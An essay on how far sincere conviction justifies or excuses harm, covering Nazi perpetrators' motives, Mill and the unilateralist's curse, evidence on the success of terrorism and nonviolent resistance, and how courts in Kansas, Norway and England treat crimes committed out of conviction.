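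Claudia Koonz argues more carefully that people acted from conviction in *The Nazi Conscience* (2003). She argues that the Nazis had their own moral code, which required Germans to be selfless and loyal but limited their obligations to their own people. In the years before the war, doctors, teachers and scholars spread this code in respectable language, often emphasising national renewal more than hatred. On her account, many Germans could accept their Jewish neighbours' loss of jobs and rights without going against their consciences, because they no longer thought they had moral obligations to Jews.

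Koonz's evidence is mainly about what Germans read, heard and taught in the 1930s, and it is stronger for the professionals who wrote the racial textbooks than for Browning's reservists, who had grown up before the Nazis came to power. Both historians may be right about the people they studied most closely. A young official in Berlin could plan deportations because he believed in the racial state, while a policeman in Józefów carried them out because everyone else did. Some people surely had both motives, and an official whose beliefs also earned him a promotion may not have known whether he acted more from belief or ambition.

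### How can anyone know whether a killer was sincere?

Most of what we know about the men of Battalion 101 comes from statements they gave to West German investigators in the 1960s, some twenty years after the killings. The men had a reason to hide any belief in the cause. German law counts a killing as murder if it comes from "base motives", which include racial hatred, so a man who admitted he had thought the Jews deserved to die would have made himself easier to convict of murder. Their silence about ideology is therefore weak evidence that they had none.

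One of them, a metalworker, said he had tried to shoot only children. The man next to him was shooting the mothers, and the metalworker reasoned that a child could not live without its mother, so he was releasing the children from their suffering. He may have thought this in the forest at Józefów, or he may have thought of it years later because he needed to. Even if he believed it at the time, he had already agreed to shoot, and the idea only helped him decide whom. His reasoning closely fits what Bandura describes, and it would fail the stricter version of the sincerity test.

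What people do and write before anyone accuses them is usually better evidence of what they believe than what they say afterward. Sand wrote his farewell letter when he could still have stayed home. What people sacrifice is stronger evidence than what they say, though it isn't conclusive, since people also give up their lives for fame or for their friends. The evidence is especially strong when a belief stops someone from doing what he would otherwise have done. Kaliayev spared the children in the carriage although he might never have had another chance to kill the grand duke. An official who says he is only rooting out traitors, but keeps arresting people after he learns they are innocent, has some other motive.

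By these standards, Sand, Kaliayev and Brown were sincere, and most of the men at Józefów were probably not zealots. But the men at Józefów were not there on their own initiative. Himmler and others had planned the murder of the Jews, and the planners' continued use of trains and guards for it during a war they were losing is harder to explain unless they believed it had to be done.

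## How far can a sincere belief that harm will do good be trusted?

Even if we are sure that a killer like Karl Sand was sincere, we have learned very little about whether he was right. People who risk their lives for a cause are nearly all sincere, whichever side they are on, so sincerity does little to distinguish those with true beliefs from those with false ones. Anyone who feels certain that some harm is necessary has to take into account the well-meaning people who felt just as certain and were wrong.

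### Mill on certainty

In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argued that people who suppress an opinion because they are sure it is false assume that "their certainty is the same thing as absolute certainty". He observed that nearly everyone admits to being fallible, but few take precautions against it. When they doubt their own judgement, they rely on what "the world" thinks, which usually means their own party, sect, church or class. Mill thought that accident decides which of these a man trusts, since the same causes that made him a churchman in London would have made him a Buddhist or a Confucian in Peking.

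Mill's best example is Marcus Aurelius, the Roman emperor and philosopher, whom Mill considered the gentlest and wisest ruler of his age. On Mill's account, Marcus authorised the persecution of Christians out of duty, because he believed that reverence for the gods held a fragile society together and that Christianity would break it apart. Historians now doubt that he ordered much of the persecution himself, but Mill's challenge is still a good one. He says that nobody should persecute others for the public good without first asking whether he is wiser and better than Marcus Aurelius.

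A persecutor might say he is suppressing a doctrine because it is harmful, without claiming to know it is false. Mill answers that whether an opinion is harmful is itself a matter of opinion, as open to dispute as the opinion itself. The belief that a killing would make the world better is also open to dispute.

Mill accepted that people must act on beliefs that may be mistaken, since otherwise no government could collect taxes or fight a war. He thought they may rely on an opinion that everyone has been free to contest and nobody has refuted, but not in the same way if they have stopped others from refuting it. Mill was defending free speech, but his argument applies even more strongly to killing. An emperor who bans a book can later lift the ban, but an inquisitor who burns a heretic has killed someone who might have corrected him.

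### The unilateralist's curse

Mistakes become more likely when many fallible people could each do the same thing. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group of people who all want what is best for everyone, and who can each take some step without the others' agreement. Even if most of them see that the step is harmful, it will be taken if one of them wrongly thinks it is good. The person who acts is likely to be the one who most overestimates the step's value, just as the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize's value.

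In 1859, for example, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia. Thomas Austin, a rich landowner, imported a dozen or two, reportedly saying that a few rabbits "could do little harm". Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

To see how strong the effect is, suppose an act has a true value of −1, so that it does more harm than good. Each person's estimate is the true value plus a random error, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. People act if their estimate is above zero, so they act wrongly only if their error is greater than 1. The chance of this for one person is

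*p* = 1 − Φ(1) ≈ 1 − 0.84 = 0.16,

where Φ(1) is the chance that the error is less than 1. If five people could act, the harm is avoided only if all five judge correctly. The chance that at least one acts is therefore

1 − 0.84⁵ ≈ 0.58.

None of the five is selfish or biased, and each would judge correctly about five times in six. Yet the group will probably do the harm. On average, the most optimistic of the five overestimates the act by about 1.16, which is just enough to make it look slightly good. The danger grows quickly with the number of people:

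| People who could act | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 20 | 97% |

Political murder is presumably much worse than this, but many more people are in a position to commit it. If an act is worth −3, each person has only about a 1 in 740 chance of mistaking it for a good one. Among a thousand people, there is still a 74 per cent chance that at least one will. Many German students disliked Kotzebue in 1819, and only one of them had to conclude that killing him would help. A movement can therefore produce a murderer even if almost all of its members have sound judgement.

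The calculation assumes that everyone shares the same goal, that their errors are independent and as likely to be too low as too high, and that the act is worth the same whoever does it. It also assumes that people take their own estimates at face value. Real zealots often don't fit these assumptions. Sand and his friends shared many teachers and books, so they probably tended to make the same mistakes. That weakens the curse, because five people who share an error are more like one person making a single estimate, but it also makes their agreement poor evidence that they are right.

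A zealot may also think that his comrades agree with him but are afraid to act. If he is right, their inaction is no evidence against his plan. But he should check, and he should be suspicious of the belief because it conveniently lets him dismiss their inaction.

### What the lone optimist should do

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the unilateralist's curse. The simplest way to do this is to share information and reasons before anyone acts. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its dangers together. The pause lasted until the following February, when scientists agreed on guidelines at a conference in Asilomar, California.

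People who can't consult each other can still correct their own estimates by asking what the act is probably worth if nobody else thinks it is a good idea. In one version of the model, possible acts have true values spread normally around zero, with a standard deviation of 1. Each of two people should act only if their estimate is above 0.54, and each of four only if it is above 1. If four people follow this rule, the chance that at least one of them does an act worth −1 falls from 50 per cent to about 9 per cent.

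Few people can do such sums for a real decision, so it may be more practical to let the group decide while continuing to disagree with it, or to "comply in action, defy in thought". People can do this by obeying existing laws and customs, holding a majority vote, or imagining how such a vote would go. In the example with five people, the chance that a majority favours the harmful act is only about 3 per cent. Even letting the tallest person decide would reduce the risk from 58 per cent to 16, because only one person could make the mistake.

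### Does violence for a cause achieve its aims?

If the curse affects political violence, people who choose violence should tend to overrate what it can achieve. In *Why Terrorism Does Not Work*, Abrahms (2006) examined the 28 organisations that the US State Department had listed as foreign terrorist groups since 2001. Together they had 42 political aims and achieved three of them, or 7 per cent. Hezbollah drove international peacekeepers and later Israeli troops out of southern Lebanon, and the Tamil Tigers won control of part of Sri Lanka, which they have since lost. Counting more limited gains as successes raises the figure only to 17 per cent.

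Groups that attacked civilians more often than military targets achieved none of their aims. Abrahms thinks this is because people whose fellow citizens are being murdered conclude that the attackers want to destroy their whole society, even when the attackers demand only a piece of land. He also quotes the political scientist Robert Pape, who says terrorists typically share their goals with many other people and are simply "the most optimistic about the usefulness of violence", which is the trait the curse would select for.

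These figures probably make terrorism look somewhat less effective than it is. Groups that win often disband or enter government, so a list of active groups tends to miss them. Many of the listed groups also had aims that hardly any method could have achieved, such as a communist revolution in Greece, though pursuing such aims is also a reason to doubt their judgement.

In *Why Civil Resistance Works*, Stephan and Chenoweth compared major violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of which tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time and violent ones 26 per cent. They think nonviolent campaigns do better because more people will join a strike or a boycott than a guerrilla army, and because soldiers are more likely to change sides when ordered to shoot unarmed people.

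In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, Chenoweth (2020) used data up to 2019 and found almost the same overall success rates, 51 per cent for nonviolent revolutions and 26 per cent for violent ones. Since 2010, however, fewer than 34 per cent of nonviolent revolutions and only 8 per cent of violent ones had succeeded. Harvard's Nonviolent Action Lab says that about 90 per cent of mass movements demanding democracy have been defeated since 2010, though it may be measuring something different.

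Critics seriously doubt the comparison because failed peaceful protests attract less attention than failed wars, so researchers may have missed many of them. Dworschak (2023), in *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, reran the eight main statistical models in Chenoweth and Stephan's 2011 book. The advantage of nonviolence was not statistically significant in three of them. In the most comprehensive of the other five, adding a single failed nonviolent campaign was usually enough to make the advantage insignificant.

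Popular movements may also be more likely to choose peaceful methods, as Onken, Shemia-Goeke and Martin (2021) point out in *Learning from criticisms of civil resistance*, in which case their success would owe more to their popularity than to their methods. The paper also discusses work by Alexei Anisin, who separated strictly nonviolent campaigns from those that included rioting or fighting back against the police, and found that the strictly nonviolent ones did worse. But his categories are debatable. For example, he classed a campaign in Madagascar as violent, although news reports mentioned stone-throwing in only 2 per cent of its events.

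The newest and harshest criticism comes from Crabtree and Holbein (2026). In *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, they conclude that Chenoweth and Stephan misreported some results and that the data do not clearly show that nonviolent campaigns are substantially more effective. They also found no evidence that nonviolence backfires. Dworschak likewise denies that his results show that violence works better.

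So it is uncertain whether peaceful methods work better, but someone who wants to kill for a cause needs evidence that killing works better, and these studies provide none. Nonviolent campaigns also have far fewer deaths per head than armed ones, according to Chenoweth and Shay's *Updating nonviolent campaigns*.

"Success" in these studies means that a campaign achieved its aims, which may not be good for anyone else. The Khmer Rouge succeeded in taking over Cambodia in 1975, and well over a million people died under their rule. A would-be assassin has to be right that his victim is a real threat, that the death will remove the threat, that nothing gentler would work, and that what follows will be better. If he is 80 per cent sure of each of these, given that the earlier ones are true, he should be only about 41 per cent sure of all four.

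### Hare on firm rules

R. M. Hare, who tried to refute fanatics with a version of the Golden Rule, also explained why people should usually refuse to do harm even when it seems best. In *Moral Thinking* he distinguished two levels of moral thought. At the intuitive level, people follow fairly simple principles they learned when young, such as not killing or torturing anyone, and are strongly reluctant to break them. At the critical level, they work out what would be best for everyone affected, both to choose their principles and to decide what to do when principles conflict.

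Hare imagined an "archangel" who knows everything and has no human weaknesses, and so could work out the best act each time without relying on simple principles. People are short of time and information, and they easily persuade themselves that whatever they want is for the best. Hare was a utilitarian, but he thought people would generally do more good by keeping to well-chosen principles than by calculating the consequences of each act.

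Suppose a hundred people are each convinced that killing one person would save ten lives, and five of them are right. If they all act, they kill a hundred people and save fifty. A rule that forbids all the killings would therefore save fifty lives on balance, even though it would stop five people from doing what would have been best.

Some utilitarians call it "rule worship" to follow a rule when breaking it would do more good. Suppose a hundred people believe they are in that situation, and only five are right. The criticism is fair if someone knows he is one of the five. But all hundred believe they are, so feeling sure is no evidence of it. To know, a person would need evidence that the other ninety-five lack. Kant's rule of caution gives similar advice without counting lives, since it forbids people to act unless they are certain the act is not wrong.

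Bernard Williams objected that Hare's two levels of moral thinking are hard to combine in one mind. Someone who regards the rule against killing as a useful device will be tempted to set it aside when it no longer seems useful. That temptation is dangerous, particularly in clever people. It is probably safer to be someone who would find it very hard to kill an innocent person, whatever the argument.

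Firm rules can also be bad. People who returned runaway slaves to their owners were obeying a rule, and they might have done better to question it. But zealots rarely go wrong by following the rule against killing too strictly.

Philosophers disagree about whether such rules are moral principles or only aids to judgement. Bostrom and colleagues note that a rule consequentialist, who judges acts by the rules whose general acceptance would have the best results, could treat their proposals as moral principles. On that view, one of the five who killed would have acted wrongly even though he saved ten lives. Those who treat the rules only as aids could say that he did what was best but took a reckless risk.

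### Would caution have stopped justified resistance?

In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg gave newspapers the Pentagon Papers, a secret official history of the Vietnam War. Most people with access to the documents presumably thought nobody should leak them, so the principle of conformity seems to imply that he should have kept quiet. Bostrom and colleagues raise this case as an objection to their own principle, and concede that lone dissenters have often brought about progress. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, objects that people tend to mention the curse when they want to stop somebody else from acting.

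A harder case is Georg Elser, a German carpenter who spent weeks hiding a bomb in a pillar of the Munich beer hall where Hitler was to speak on 8 November 1939. He told his interrogators that he had wanted to prevent greater bloodshed. Hitler left thirteen minutes before the explosion, which killed eight people, including a waitress. Elser acted alone, and his neighbours would surely have opposed his plan, but many people now honour him for trying.

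Bostrom and colleagues have two replies that help with Elser's case. First, other pressures may already hold people back too much. Most Germans who might have killed Hitler were afraid or felt bound to obey him, so their failure to try was poor evidence that they thought killing him would do harm. Second, an imaginary vote on the act might include everyone it would affect. Poles and Jews had more at stake than most of Elser's neighbours, and they would probably have voted differently.

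How far to trust a belief that an act is justified also depends on whether the act can be undone. Strikers can go back to work if they turn out to be wrong, but someone who kills a playwright cannot undo the killing. Irreversible acts therefore need much better evidence. This doesn't always favour doing nothing, because inaction can also allow irreversible harm, such as the deaths of the people Hitler was having killed in Poland.

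Consent matters too. A hunger striker who has misjudged the situation harms mainly herself, and a volunteer in a resistance movement has accepted the risk of dying for it. Requiring everyone's consent would protect every tyrant, because no tyrant agrees to his own overthrow. But resisters can ask whether the people they mean to help want this kind of help, and they need a much stronger justification for endangering bystanders, which is why the waitress's death is the most serious objection to what Elser did.

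Scrutiny by outsiders who might disagree is perhaps the most useful check. An inquisitor who consults other inquisitors is relying on what Mill called his "world". Ellsberg took his documents to editors, who could decide whether to print them, and the public could then judge their contents. Elser could discuss his plan only with people he trusted completely, but the main facts behind it were public, since Germany had invaded Poland two months earlier. Sand had less excuse for keeping his reasoning to himself, because he could have published an answer to Kotzebue's weekly paper and found out what people who disagreed with him thought of it.

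## How do courts treat crimes committed out of conviction?

When Daniel Ellsberg stood trial for leaking the Pentagon Papers, his lawyer asked him why he had copied them. By Ellsberg's account, the prosecutor objected that the question was irrelevant, and the judge agreed. The judge later dismissed the case because of government misconduct, so the jury never reached a verdict.

The judge was applying a general rule that motive is no defence to a crime. Prosecutors usually have to prove that someone did a prohibited act intentionally or recklessly, but not why they did it. In 1961, for example, British campaigners against nuclear weapons planned to block the runway of an airbase. Prosecutors charged six of them with conspiring to enter it for a purpose harmful to the state. The campaigners answered that they wanted to save the state from nuclear war. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest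 court, upheld their convictions. It reasoned that their purpose was to stop the aircraft from flying, and that their hope of preventing a war was only their motive.

One reason courts don't excuse crimes committed out of conviction is that victims are entitled to the law's protection whatever other people think of them. Another is that judges would otherwise have to decide which causes are good. The Kansas Supreme Court has also warned that excusing crimes because of sincere moral beliefs would be "tantamount to sanctioning anarchy".

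Motive can still affect the outcome of a case. Prosecutors can decide not to bring charges, and juries can acquit people they sympathise with. A few crimes include a motive in their definition, and some defences depend on what the person was trying to prevent. Judges often consider motive when choosing a sentence.

### Scott Roeder's plea of necessity

Scott Roeder became a strong opponent of abortion after converting to Christianity in 1992. The next year he began to consider attacking George Tiller, one of the few American doctors who performed late abortions. He thought about cutting off Tiller's hands with a sword, but decided he had to kill him. Tiller's home and clinic were well guarded, so Roeder chose Tiller's church in Wichita, Kansas, and shot him in the head during a Sunday service on 31 May 2009. Roeder told the jury that the legal process had failed and that "these babies were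 dying every day". The jury convicted him of premeditated murder.

Roeder appealed, partly because the trial judge had not let him plead necessity. This defence allows people to break the law to prevent something worse, as when a hiker caught in a blizzard breaks into an empty cabin. In 2014 the Kansas Supreme Court, in *State of Kansas v. Scott P. Roeder*, tested his case against the four conditions that he had proposed himself:

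1. **He chose the lesser evil.** The court said that the evil he wanted to prevent had to be one the law recognised. Prosecutors had accused Tiller only of breaking procedural rules, and a jury had acquitted him. The court compared the murder to killing a lorry driver for not keeping his logbook up to date.
2. **The harm was imminent.** Tiller's next abortions were about 22 hours away, and Roeder had been planning to kill him for years.
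3. **He reasonably expected his act to prevent the harm.** The court thought that he arguably met this condition.
4. **He had no legal alternative.** Roeder had boasted of persuading women outside the clinic not to have abortions, so he knew of one.

The comparison with the lorry driver is unfair to Roeder's belief that he was saving children. But the court did not need to refute that belief, because it held that the law had already weighed abortion against murder and that he could not replace the law's judgement with his own.

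This makes the necessity defense of little use against an unjust law. A court that regarded slavery as lawful would not have accepted the argument, from someone who helped a runaway slave escape, that slavery was the greater evil. A person can therefore be legally guilty of an act that was morally permissible, though few people would say this of Roeder.

### Is an honest belief enough?

Roeder also argued that he was guilty of manslaughter at most. Kansas law allowed people to use deadly force if they reasonably believed it was necessary to save someone else from imminent death or serious injury. If their belief was honest but unreasonable, the killing was manslaughter rather than murder. Roeder said he honestly believed he was saving lives, and that this was all that mattered.

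An earlier Kansas decision gave him some support. In that case, a man had killed his parents because voices told him that they were going to kill his sons. The court said the test was what the killer believed, but it refused to reduce the charge because his belief came from a psychotic delusion.

The judges in Roeder's case rejected a purely subjective test, noting that it could let the hijackers of 11 September 2001 claim that they were defending others. They held that a killer's belief can reduce the charge only if the circumstances he believed in would have legally justified the killing if they had been real.

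The court contrasted Roeder with Qualls, who shot someone in a bar fight because he thought the other man was drawing a gun. Qualls would have had a right to shoot if there had been a gun, so his jury should have had the option of manslaughter. Roeder correctly believed that Tiller would perform abortions the next day, but Kansas law did not allow anyone to kill a doctor to prevent lawful operations. The court upheld Roeder's conviction but struck out the fifty-year ban on parole because a judge, not a jury, had found the facts that justified it.

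Courts consider whether the act would have been lawful if the defendant's factual beliefs had been true. This is almost the same test we use to separate a zealot's factual mistakes from his moral ones, except that there we consider whether the act would have been morally permissible.

English law treats factual mistakes more leniently. If someone honestly but unreasonably thinks he is under attack, perhaps because he mistakes a rescuer for a mugger, the jury must judge him on the facts as he believed them and may acquit him altogether. But the jury, not the defendant, decides whether the force was reasonable in those circumstances, so a defendant will not be acquitted because he thinks stabbing is a reasonable response to blasphemy.

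### Anders Breivik's trial

Anders Breivik admitted the killings of July 2011 and asked for an acquittal. He said his attacks were "preventive" and he had acted from necessity. He called the government employees he bombed and the teenagers he shot at a Labour Party youth camp "legitimate targets".

In *The 22 July case* (2012), the Oslo District Court rejected the defendant's necessity plea in two sentences, saying that neither Norway's necessity rules nor human rights law allows anyone to murder people to further extreme political goals. The court did not discuss whether he sincerely believed that Norway was in danger, because even a sincere belief would not have helped him.

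The court spent much longer on Breivik's sanity. In Norway, people who were psychotic when they committed a crime are exempt from punishment, even if the psychosis had nothing to do with the crime. The prosecutors mainly asked the court to commit him to psychiatric care. Two court-appointed psychiatrists had found psychotic delusions, including a belief that he had a right to choose whom to kill. Two others had found extreme political opinions and a deliberate disregard for other views.

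The final part of the judgment, published as *Verdict and Sentence in the Anders Breivik Trial* (2012), explains why the judges agreed with the second pair of psychiatrists. The first pair had not considered Breivik's statements in the light of the far-right subculture to which he claimed to belong, and no other health professional who assessed him had found psychosis. The judges concluded beyond reasonable doubt that he was sane.

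A belief is less likely to count as a delusion if other people share it. People pick up ideas from those around them by ordinary means, so a shared belief is weaker evidence of illness. A shared belief can still be wrong, but the court was deciding whether Breivik was ill, not whether his beliefs were sensible.

His beliefs then counted against him. The court sentenced him to 21 years of preventive detention, which judges can extend by up to five years at a time for as long as he remains dangerous. To impose this sentence, the judges had to find that an ordinary prison term would not protect society. One of their reasons was that he still believed the murders were legitimate and that he needed extreme violence to achieve his goals.

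### When someone believes that God commanded a killing

Many English-speaking countries base their insanity defence on a rule that English judges set out in 1843, after a deluded man named Daniel M'Naghten shot the prime minister's secretary. Under this rule, defendants are not guilty if a disease of the mind prevented them from knowing what they were doing or that it was wrong.

Courts disagree about what "wrong" means in the insanity defence. In 1952 an English court heard the case of a man who had given his suicidal wife a fatal dose of aspirin and told the police that he supposed they would hang him. The judges held that "wrong" meant "against the law", and that his remark showed he knew his act was illegal.

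In New York in 1915, Judge Benjamin Cardozo had taken the other view. He imagined a loving mother who kills her baby because she insanely believes that God has appeared to her and ordered the sacrifice. She knows that the law forbids murder, but Cardozo thought it would be a mockery to say that she knows her act is wrong. American lawyers call this the "deific decree" exception. The defendant, a priest named Hans Schmidt, did not benefit from it. He had said that God told him to kill a woman, but later admitted that he made this up.

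Cardozo did not mean to excuse religious zealots, and added that a member of a cult that requires human sacrifice is still responsible for carrying one out. In 1983 the Supreme Court of Washington State applied a similar limit to Rodney Crenshaw, who killed his wife because he thought she had been unfaithful. Crenshaw said his faith required the killing, but the court distinguished following a faith's teachings from having a delusion that God has directly commanded an act.

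The exception therefore covers people who hear God because they are ill, but not people whose teachers told them what God wants. Joel, who grew up in a sect and killed his aunt, would be guilty. Anyone who thinks blameless moral ignorance is an excuse will find this hard to defend, because Joel may have had no better chance than the mother to see that he was wrong. The law's main justification is practical. Psychiatrists can look for signs of illness other than the crime itself, whereas nearly every violent movement teaches its members that violence is right.

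Critics also question why the command has to come from God. A woman whose illness convinces her that killing her baby will save the world seems no more to blame if she thinks the idea was her own than if she thinks God commanded it. Some courts take the fairer approach of treating belief in a divine command as one example of how illness can destroy a person's grasp of right and wrong.

Kansas, by contrast, has abolished the part of the insanity defence that concerns knowing right from wrong. Defendants there can use evidence of mental illness to show that they did not intend to kill, but not to show that they thought the killing was right. The US Supreme Court allowed this in *Kahler v. Kansas* (2020). In his dissent, Justice Stephen Breyer compared a man who shoots someone he takes for a dog with a man who shoots someone because he thinks a dog ordered him to. Kansas would acquit only the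 first, though Breyer saw no moral difference between them. The majority replied that a Kansas judge can still take the illness into account at sentencing.

### Leniency for conscientious protesters

Sincere belief more often helps defendants at sentencing than at trial. In *R v Jones* (2006), the House of Lords heard appeals from people who had broken into British military bases to obstruct the invasion of Iraq. They argued that they were preventing the crime of aggression. The judges rejected this argument because aggression was a crime in international law but not in English law. Lord Hoffmann added that civil disobedience had a long and honourable history in Britain, and described a kind of bargain in which protesters act with a sense of proportion and accept their punishment, and in return the authorities show restraint and courts take the protesters' motives into account.

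The bargain came under strain when climate protesters began seeking much greater disruption. Roger Hallam, a founder of Just Stop Oil, received five years in prison for helping to plan a protest in November 2022 in which dozens of people climbed onto gantries above the M25, the motorway around London. He and 15 others appealed, and in *Julian Roger Hallam & Ors v R* (2025) the Court of Appeal set out how judges should treat motive in such cases.

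The court said that it would have been a mistake to give the appellants' conscientious motives no weight. Such motives affect how culpable protesters are, but they count for less as the action becomes more extreme. Protesters can still be highly culpable, and judges need not say how much they have reduced a sentence because of motive. In an earlier case, a judge had taken 25 per cent off the sentences of two men who closed a bridge on the M25. The Court of Appeal called this arguably generous, since the men had set out to cause as much disruption as they could. It also distinguished between trying to persuade people and trying to force them to act.

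According to Climate Case Chart's *R v Hallam and others*, the court cut the sentences of Hallam and his four fellow planners to between 30 months and four years. It also reduced the sentence of one person who had climbed the gantries and dismissed the other ten appeals.

The court takes no position on whether the protesters are right. It is lenient because restrained protesters do less harm and because a lighter sentence may be enough to persuade them to obey the law in future. Neither reason supports leniency for someone who plans to keep breaking the law until he wins.

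### When an ideological purpose makes a crime worse

Under Britain's Terrorism Act 2000, an act of terrorism normally has three features:

1. It involves something like serious violence, serious damage to property or danger to life.
2. The person designs it to influence a government or to intimidate the public or a section of the public.
3. The person does it to advance a political, religious, racial or ideological cause.

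Under the UK's Terrorism Act 2000, acting out of conviction is part of what makes a crime terrorism. The Court of Appeal ruled in 2007 that the Act has no exception for a noble cause, even if the government under attack is a dictatorship. Georg Elser's attempt to kill Hitler would probably fit the Act's definition of terrorism.

In June 2026 a judge had to treat moral conviction as a reason for both severity and leniency in one case. Four young supporters of the group Palestine Action had driven a van into an Elbit Systems factory near Bristol in August 2024 and spent more than twenty minutes smashing equipment. Elbit supplied weapons to Israel, and the four believed that the weapons would kill civilians in Gaza. Insurers paid out £1.175 million. One of the four, Samuel Corner, also hit a police sergeant on the back with a sledgehammer.

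None of the four faced a terrorism charge, but English judges must pass a heavier sentence if an ordinary crime has a "terrorist connection". A defence lawyer argued that the four should receive lighter sentences because they had acted from conscience. The judge disagreed. In his written ruling, *R v Head and others*, Johnson (2026) also rejected the argument that damage to property cannot count as terrorism unless it comes from violence meant to terrorise people. The finding drew public criticism, as The Justice Gap's *‘Terrorist connection’ factored into sentencing of Pro-Palestinian Activists* (2026) reports.

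The judge, Johnson (2026), said in *R v Charlotte Head and others Sentencing Remarks* that "Elbit is not on trial". He refused to decide whether the company was helping to commit crimes, but he did consider what the four defendants believed and wanted. He was sure that they had meant to influence the British government and to intimidate people who worked for Elbit, so he found a terrorist connection. He increased their sentences for this, but by much less than he otherwise would have, because they had not planned to injure anyone and partly wanted to save civilians, including children.

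The judge started at five years for the damage and raised this to seven, partly because of the terrorist connection, then reduced it substantially for good character. He refused the activists the leniency available under *R v Jones*, saying that they had shown no restraint, still claimed to have acted lawfully and would not accept the consequences. Their total sentences ranged from four years and eight months to seven years and eight months, according to The Jewish Chronicle's *Palestine Action activists jailed over Elbit factory raid* (2026).

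### Do these rules follow a consistent principle?

In many of these decisions, a mistake about facts can reduce or remove a person's guilt, but a private opinion about when it is right to harm people cannot. Once someone is found guilty, motive affects the sentence because it helps show how culpable and dangerous the person is. Sincerity can therefore count in favor of a protester who sits in a road but against a man who says he would kill again.

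The principle does not easily explain why terrorism requires a cause. Suppose a rival company had paid criminals to wreck Elbit's factory and frighten its staff. The damage would be the same and the motive worse, but there would be no terrorist connection. Terrorism may do extra harm by putting pressure on a democratic government, but a blackmailer with no cause does the same when he threatens to bomb railway stations unless the government pays him. A better reason is that people with a cause are often harder to buy off or deter, and often inspire others, but judges could look for evidence of this in each case.

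Courts are also less neutral about motives than they say. English judges must increase a sentence if the offender acted out of hostility to a racial or religious group, so a man who smashes a shop window because he hates its owner's race can't expect leniency for acting on a sincere belief. This seems right, and it doesn't require judges to take sides in politics. They can recognise that wanting to save children is better than wanting to hurt foreigners without deciding whether breaking into a factory would save any children.

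The treatment of remorse is more troubling. Under Lord Hoffmann's bargain, protesters earn leniency partly by admitting that they broke the law and accepting the punishment. A protester who honestly believes her act was lawful risks a longer sentence by saying so in court, while one who cares less about the cause can easily apologise. The extra time makes sense as a way to protect the public, because she is more likely to do it again. It is much harder to justify as deserved punishment, since her honesty does not make her act any worse.
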